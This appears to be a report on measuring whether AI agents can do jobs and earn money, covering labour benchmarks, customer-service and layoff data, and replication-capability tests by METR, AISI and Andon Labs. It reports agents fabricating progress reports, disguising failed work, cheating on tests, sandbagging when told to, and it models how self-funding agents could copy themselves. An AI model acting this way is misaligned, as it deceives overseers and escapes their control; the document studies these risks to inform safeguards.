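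GPT-5 failed 61% of the tasks, and graders called roughly 3% of those failures catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer and recommending fraud. That is about 1 task in 55, so an agent that did one of these tasks every working day would make four or five catastrophic mistakes a year. Newer models very probably make fewer, but the headline score doesn't show how many.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks, all of them in text. Experienced workers evaluated AI's work more than 60,000 times, on over 6,000 tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations. The researchers found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If that continues, AI should come to do most of the tasks in more and more jobs, but still one at a time, with somebody else deciding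 what to do next.

### TheAgentCompany and SWE-Lancer

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm with its own internal websites and data. The agent browses the web, writes code, runs programs and exchanges messages with simulated colleagues, who may have information it needs. These exchanges make the test closer to office life than GDPval, although the colleagues are software and each task starts afresh.

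The best agent completed 30% of the tasks, mostly the simpler ones. Because the tasks all come from one kind of firm, a very high score would be some evidence that an agent could do most of the tasks in certain jobs there, but 30% shows only that it could do some of them.

SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark that tests models on real freelance programming jobs from Upwork. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it as containing over 1,400 tasks, for which clients had paid more than $1 million in total. Some are small repairs, while others are new features worth up to $32,000. Automated tests, checked three times by experienced engineers, determine whether the code works. In a second group of tasks, the model acts as a manager and chooses between technical proposals. Its choice counts as correct if it matches the original manager's.

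Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of SWE-Lancer's programming tasks and 44.9% of its management tasks. The tasks it passed had a combined price of about $403,000. This is less progress towards Suleyman's $1 million than it sounds, because nobody paid the model and it didn't have to find a client or agree a price. As evidence that AI can replace workers, SWE-Lancer shows only that it can do individual tasks, though they were tasks that somebody really wanted done.

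Both results are now out of date, as agents have become far better at programming since. The results OpenAI published at the launch of GPT-6 Astra cover neither test. In the October 2026 rankings from Scale Labs, a testing group at the data company Scale AI, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, which also uses long programming tasks. A current agent would almost certainly do much better on SWE-Lancer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

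### The Remote Labor Index

Freelancers sell finished projects, which are larger than most test tasks. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They collected 550 projects, discarded more than half and added some from other sources, which left 240. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the work and the version a professional delivered. The projects took people 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5, and their combined price was $143,991.

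Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, which is about half the average price of a project.

Many of the early failures were crude. About 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Some had more than one of these faults. One agent delivered an 8-second video to a client who wanted 8 minutes. Another designed a house that looked different from one picture to the next.

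The scores have risen quickly. The July figures come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a report by the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that developed the index with Scale AI. The October figures come from Scale Labs.

| Agent or model | Date | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
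| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |

Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one project, which is too small a gap to rank them. The rise from 6 projects to 51 is far too large to be luck, but some of it comes from better conditions for the agents. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project, and Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for changes. Better models probably explain more of the rise, because Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after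 the testers had added software and extended the time limit.

An accepted project can still be expensive. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on each of the 240 projects, the cost would have been about $950 for each of the 38 accepted, while freelancers charged $600 on average. The real figure is lower, since the testers set the limit high enough that most projects would finish below it. But a client would also have to work out which 38 deliverables were good.

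The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex, so the reliability of the newer scores should be checked again.

Despite its name, the index doesn't represent remote work as a whole. Its 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with a client or a team, which is probably hard for agents. It also excludes back-end programming, which agents are very good at, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the evaluation website. It is therefore unclear whether the score is too high or too low as an estimate for remote work in general.

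Like GDPval, the index tests only whether an AI can do a task, although its tasks are larger and real clients paid for most of them. A freelance designer also has to find clients, discuss what they want and make changes when they are unhappy, none of which is part of the index's 240 projects.

### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one test and 6% on another

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in most of GDPval's comparisons and failed nearly all the freelance projects.

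| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical result | A document, spreadsheet or set of slides | 3D models, videos, drawings or audio |
| Information provided | Everything needed | Everything needed |
| What the judges decide | Which of two unlabelled pieces of work is better | Whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's |
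| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Task length can't explain much of the difference between the results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval, the early models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and got steadily worse as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

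The kind of file matters more. Language models are at their best with text and code, and spreadsheets and reports are close to both. They have more trouble with something like a jeweller's ring design, which has to look right from every side. When Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring, it did much better than earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone still looked amateurish. Even ordinary office documents can cause trouble if they are long and complicated. The data company Surge AI had doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals write 100 tasks about the kinds of documents they read at work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on these tasks, although it scored 94.6% on a well-known set of very hard science questions.

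An agent also has to notice its own mistakes, which is difficult if it can't properly open and inspect what it has made. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was misshapen, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and found that it was fooled much as a careless client would be. The judge would have accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

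Checking their work helps agents when they can do it. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and look for errors, it inspected its work in 97% of cases, up from 15%. Together with other changes to the instructions, this raised its score by 5 percentage points. The critic that reviewed freelance projects in July 2026 uses the same idea.

The Remote Labor Index does not clearly have a stricter standard than GDPval. GDPval is harsher in one respect, because it counts usable work as a failure if the human's is better. Graders most often judged GPT-5's failures acceptable but not as good as the human's work. But the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often have several parts, and one missing file can make a client reject all of them, while the typical GDPval task asks for a single file. The index's evaluators also know which version is the AI's, which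 may make them look harder for faults.

GDPval's graders may also have been swayed by neat formatting. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests this because Claude did much better in 2025 on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs than on plain text. Some tasks have also become easier with time. About 5% of the public ones are set at a time that has now passed, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model can now look up what happened.

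Unlike an ordinary job, both tests supply everything the agent needs, so missing information doesn't explain the gap. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions for some tasks to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure, GPT-5 did worse. Another test, APEX-Agents, hides the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects. The best model in February 2026 scored only 30%, although the test's designers had also chosen tasks that models found hard.

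Newer models are better at noticing gaps in their information and asking useful questions. On a test of this skill in Scale Labs' October rankings, Muse Wonder scored 79.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. A manager might well keep a new bookkeeper who failed to ask the right question a third of the time, despite the inconvenience.

### Agents that were given a post

Developers have begun to report results from longer tests. OpenAI describes Agents' Last Exam as a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 59.3% for that model. Scores from different dates are hard to compare. OpenAI put Claude Fable 5 at 40.5% in July 2026 and at 48.7% when it launched GPT-6 Astra, probably because it had changed the set-up or the version of the test. A long workflow is still a task that somebody else has defined, so a high score doesn't show that an agent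 could hold a job.

The journalist Evan Ratliff tried something closer to that in 2025. He founded a start-up called HurumoAI, where his colleagues were AI agents with names, job titles, email accounts and voices for phone calls. He described the results in the magazine Wired and in his podcast, *Shell Game*.

The agents could write code and emails, but they often reported work they hadn't done. Ash Roy, the agent in charge of technology, phoned Ratliff to say that user testing had finished and that the app ran 40% faster on mobile phones. There had been no user testing, and Ash had made up the figure. The agents also did nothing until something prompted them, and then had trouble stopping. After Ratliff joked about a company trip, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the credit he had bought to run them.

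Ratliff got better results after a student wrote software that let him limit how many times each agent could speak in a meeting. Within about three months, the company had a working prototype of a website that wastes time online on its users' behalf. By then Ratliff was doing much of a manager's work, including deciding when meetings ended.

Ratliff's agents had job titles, but they did tasks when he prompted them and did not hold their jobs in the third sense. The test covered one company, used 2025 models and had no human team for comparison. He was also making a podcast, which gave him a reason to feature failures over routine work. The invented progress report is still a serious problem for an employer, because a manager who can't trust such reports has to check everything.

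The longest public trials of AI agents in a job are probably those at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco and café in Stockholm. The agents, Luna and Mona, each worked as a manager for months and had to deal with whatever came up, so these trials test whether an AI can hold a job. The results so far suggest that an AI can stay in a job for a long time without doing it well. Neither job is remote in the usual sense, since the staff are in a building the manager can't enter, but both managers do all their own work through a computer.

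### Employers that used AI for customer service

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. It also said customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and came back with the same problem 25% less often.

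In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant, which it estimated later in 2025 was doing the work of 853 people.

Klarna calculated the figure of 700 from the amount of work the AI did, so it doesn't mean that the AI took over the jobs of 700 particular people. If AI answers the simple questions, the company needs fewer employees, and those who remain get a higher proportion of difficult questions. Klarna's experience is therefore good evidence that AI can do most of the tasks in a customer service department and make some posts unnecessary. Because people still handled a third of the chats, it is weak evidence that AI can do all the work of any one post.

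Klarna chose which figures to publish while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Resolution time and repeat contacts can both improve while customers become less satisfied, as happened at Alibaba. Siemiatkowski's later admission is more convincing than the original announcement because it was embarrassing.

Commonwealth Bank reversed the job cuts it had made after introducing AI, so those cuts don't support any of the four meanings. Neither company ran a randomised trial, and we don't know how many others had a similar experience without reporting it.

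### Layoffs and missing jobs

According to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, the layoff-tracking firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. In the official notices from New York, companies attribute hardly any layoffs to AI. The two counts cover different places and periods, but a gap this large suggests that the counts depend heavily on how companies are asked for their reasons.

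These figures would not show that an AI held anyone's job, even if every company told the truth. Suppose a firm has ten bookkeepers, each working 40 hours a week, and an agent saves each of them 12 hours. The firm now needs 120 fewer hours a week, so it can lay off three people and truthfully say AI was the reason. The agent has done 30% of the work in ten jobs without holding any of them. The firm could also have laid off three people because it bought a new payment system, or because it needed the money to pay for AI that doesn't yet work.

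A layoff attributed to AI could therefore fit any of the four meanings of replacement. The number of such layoffs reported may be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming falling sales, or too low, because many companies would rather not mention AI.

Missing white-collar jobs are even harder to interpret. Economists estimate them by comparing the actual number of jobs with the number they would have expected from earlier growth, so the result depends on the growth rate they assume. An industry that starts with 10 million jobs would have about 11.3 million after six years of 2% annual growth, but about 10.9 million at 1.5%. Choosing one rate over the other changes the estimate of missing jobs by about 330,000, whatever effect AI has had.

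If the shortfall is real, it may be due to high interest rates, earlier overhiring or work moving abroad. AI could also be a large part of the cause, even if it doesn't hold any of the jobs itself, because firms that use it may not replace people who leave. Researchers can't trace the duties of a missing job back to a former employee, so a shortfall is at most indirect evidence that AI has made some jobs unnecessary.

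Demand for work can also change without disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services had shifted, that clients were asking for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work for freelancers, but the finding is plausible and fits the view that jobs get redefined as AI takes over parts of them.

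To find out whether an AI had taken over Helen's job, someone would have to trace her duties, as in a whole-job trial. If they had been divided among an agent, a payment system and two colleagues, Helen would have lost her job without any AI holding it.

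## Money-making as a dangerous capability

An agent that can make money for its owner might also be able to make money for itself. Computing power and human labour are for sale, so an AI that could pay for them might not need its developer to keep it running. Safety researchers have therefore been testing models since 2023 for much the same ability that Suleyman's test is meant to measure. They treat it as a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that would make serious harm possible.

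An AI would need far less than $1 million for this. The lamp business in the earlier example made $15,000 in 90 days, before subtracting the $12,000 it cost to run the model. Leaving aside the set-up and the unpaid help, the agent could have covered its running costs and kept $3,000. At that rate, it would take about a year to save enough to run a second copy of itself for 90 days. If the price of running the model halved, the agent would have $9,000 left after 90 days, and a second copy would cost $6,000. The number of copies could then double every three months, as long as each one found an equally good business. Competition would probably stop this fairly soon, but an agent becomes much more worrying once it earns more than it costs to run, which gets easier as models get cheaper.

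### METR's twelve tasks

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called the danger "autonomous replication and adaptation". The paper came from METR, the organisation that later detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI has this ability to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
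- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install itself on new machines and improve itself
- notice that a strategy is failing and try another

The researchers worried about what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years. The copies could spend their money to become faster or more numerous, or to train better successors. Even crude crimes, such as blackmail or paying people to break the law, could do serious harm at that scale.

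The definition doesn't require an AI to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone else might leak or steal them, and METR wanted its test to be useful in that case too.

Kinniment and colleagues gave twelve tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. None involved earning money. The closest were setting up a Bitcoin wallet and tricking a student, who had agreed to take part, into revealing a university password. The tasks were meant to be easier than replication, so an AI that failed most of them would be very unlikely to be able to replicate.

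The agents completed 9 of their 48 attempts. All four found a password stored in a file, but none produced a working wallet. One created a wallet but couldn't work out how to access its credentials. Another task went wrong because an agent researched someone else with the student's name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate themselves, but the researchers could not rule it out for the next generation of models.

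The researchers were testing what the agents could do, not what they were inclined to do, so they overrode the models' refusals to do anything unethical. A money test measures ability and inclination together. If an agent earns little because it won't deceive anyone, its profit doesn't show how much it could make if it were willing to.

However, the instructions in the two kinds of test can be very similar. METR told one agent that its ultimate goal was "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". Three years later, Bottleneck Labs told its seven agents, "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

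### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a larger set of tests called RepliBench. It covers obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto the new machines and keeping it running there. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

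The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power in AISI's tests, and worse at the later steps. These tasks are simplified, and AISI's examples are passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. An agent can learn to open an account and spend money without learning to find a customer, so high scores on such tasks are only weak evidence that it could support itself. They are compatible with the results of the real trials, in which agents could hardly earn anything.

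AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to. At the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate without being told to.

### Anthropic's changing threshold

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out which abilities would require stricter safeguards. Anthropic adapted METR's idea for its early tests. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes Anthropic's version, which tested whether a model could make "meaningful progress towards accumulating resources", exploit security flaws, deceive people, and survive by itself if nobody intervened to stop it.

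Anthropic seems to have given this ability less weight since then. According to the website Live in the Future, the company at first considered self-replication serious enough to require its second-strictest level of safeguards. By late 2024 it was only a "checkpoint", meaning the company would note it but not automatically tighten its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed it from the thresholds for that level of safeguards.

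There is a reasonable case for such a change. Most adults could buy computing power online, while the worst harms feared from AI, such as new biological weapons, require expert skills. A model could therefore become dangerous in other ways before its ability to earn money caused concern. But if Live in the Future is right, a model that learned to fund and copy itself would no longer trigger those safeguards for that reason alone, so tests by outsiders would matter more.

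### Why Andon Labs began with a vending machine

In a September 2026 post called "Why we built Pion", Andon Labs says that its vending tests also began as a dangerous capability evaluation. Pion is the software its shop and café run on, and the company was opening it to other people who want an agent to run a business. The agents can use email, a telephone, a bank account and a browser.

*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the post, reports that Andon Labs started work on the simulation in late 2024 as one of a group of tests for dangerous abilities, including large-scale phishing and disabling safety measures. The company worried most that an AI might gather real resources by running a business. It thought that well-behaved AI under human supervision could make goods cheaper and create new businesses, but that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers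 didn't intend, might spend its earnings on those goals.

The company probably had this reason from the start, rather than inventing it later to look responsible. In their 2025 paper, Backlund and Petersson already wrote that many hypothetical dangerous scenarios require an AI to acquire capital. They also recognized that a public test might speed up development of the ability it was meant to warn about, because developers might train their models to do well on it. They thought the risk was worth taking because preparing for an ability requires measuring it. Anthropic likewise called its office shop a good preliminary test of whether AI can "manage and acquire economic resources", though it was also interested in how such an AI might help businesses grow.

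Andon Labs has a commercial motive as well. Y Combinator, which invested in the start-up, describes the company's product in its profile *Andon Labs* as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop" and says that relying on people for safety is "a mirage". The company wants to develop safeguards that don't depend on a person watching. According to technews, it accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents and argues that powerful automatic monitoring has to come first.

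The writer of the summary thinks Andon Labs may be opening Pion too early, because its plans for preventing misuse are still vague and people could use the same tools for fraud. But the immediate risk from honest trade looks small. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which mentioned Pion's launch, reported in its headline that Andon Labs' own shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

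### When one result is both a signpost and a warning

If making money takes many different skills, an agent that does it is probably fairly general. If money buys computing power and labour, the agent also has part of what it would need to operate without its developer. So a sceptic who accepts a profit as proof of generality seems bound to also accept it as a reason for caution.

But a test of honest profit can make an AI look safer than it is. Such a test should disqualify an agent that lies or steals, even though the agent might be able to support itself that way. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, Qwen billed strangers $12,350. If they had paid just over 3% of that, it would have earned back the $400 or so that an average agent cost to run.

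Fraud may also require less general ability than honest trade. An AI that was good only at deceiving people could still pay for its own computing power, so its lack of general ability would not make it harmless.

Making money through crime is also difficult, though, because victims complain, banks freeze accounts and the criminal has to stay hidden. METR (2026) found that agents could complete some software tasks that would take people weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions. It based this on several benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from AI companies. Agents may therefore be better at starting to earn money dishonestly than at continuing to do so.

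To replicate, an AI would need several abilities besides earning money. Suppose replication takes four independent steps and an agent has a 60% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. It would need about an 84% chance at each step to have an even chance overall. The 13% figure is reassuring only if the agent can't keep trying, because ten independent attempts would give it about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. However, somebody would probably notice the early failures. A successful copy would also have to compete with large companies for computing power, and its suppliers could refuse to serve it once they knew what it was.

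Most profitable agents will probably never attempt any of this. When Ruth's agent sells lamps, the money goes to her company, the bank knows which human controls the account, and she can close the shop whenever she likes. The agent could steal the takings, but so could a human manager, and shop owners accept that risk because they can check the accounts and dismiss the manager. An agent's profit is a warning about what the same model might do if nobody could check its accounts or switch it off.

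An AI agent that makes payments on its own behalf may still be harder to notice if millions of other agents are making payments for their owners. AISI examined more than 1,000 finance tools published for AI agents and found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions instead of just reading data.

### Whether smaller tests would give enough warning

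By the time an AI has made $1 million and convinced a sceptic to take it seriously, it already has a dangerous capability. Suleyman's test is therefore a poor trigger for precautions, even if it would convince sceptics. Suleyman himself was uneasy about anyone running it.

The proof might still arrive a little before the danger becomes widespread. The first agent to pass will probably run on a leading company's model, which the company can withdraw. The danger is greater once anyone can download an equally capable model, because nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies. In late 2025 AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is still about that long, a six-month test of a newly released model could use up most or all of the warning time.

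Smaller tests could start the clock earlier. The thresholds below use the lamp business and its token cost of $12,000 for 90 days.

| Threshold | Profit needed in 90 days, before token cost | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Trade without a loss | $0 | Keep a shop open if someone else pays for the model |
| Cover its own costs | $12,000 | Pay to keep itself running |
| Cover the cost of two copies | $24,000 | Pay for itself and a second copy |

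An agent that reached $12,000 would be far short of Suleyman's target but would already deserve attention. Testers should recalculate the last two thresholds whenever the model's price changes, because a price cut could let an agent cross them even if its business had not improved.

Andon Labs' record suggests that small tests give some warning. According to technews, the company says that Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat its human baseline in the vending simulation in May 2025, and that the best models could run a real machine at a profit by the end of that year, about seven months later. The date when a model first beat the baseline is uncertain, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already beaten the only human player on average in the original paper. Andon Labs may have later used a different baseline or required more consistent results. Either way, a threshold based on one person's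 score is too vague to serve as a warning.

The simulation was much less useful as a warning about harder businesses. In Andon Labs' latest trial, which began on November 30, 2026, all fifteen online businesses still lost money. A good score in one kind of business may therefore predict success in similar ones, but not when an agent will be able to make a living in the open market.

Testers also need to measure dishonest earnings, which they can do without real victims. In METR's phishing task, the researchers intercepted the agent's emails and planned to play the targeted student. A larger simulation could measure how much an agent would take from invented customers if it ignored the law. Developers would have good reason to worry about an agent that made plenty of money by fraud, even if it lost money honestly and so gave no evidence of general commercial ability.

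An AI might also hide what it can do by failing on purpose. AISI found that some models can do this when told to. In more than 2,700 records of its own tests, it found no sign that any model had planned to do so, though it could not rule out deliberate failures that its monitoring had missed. Commercial trials have an advantage here, because developers who want to sell a profitable agent will try hard to get its best performance.

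A warning is useful only if developers have decided beforehand how they will respond. For example, a company could promise that once a model can earn enough to cover its running costs, it will guard the weights more closely and require a person to approve large payments. Someone who doubts that such a model is generally intelligent could still agree to this, since a narrow system that earns enough to cover its running costs would need the same precautions.
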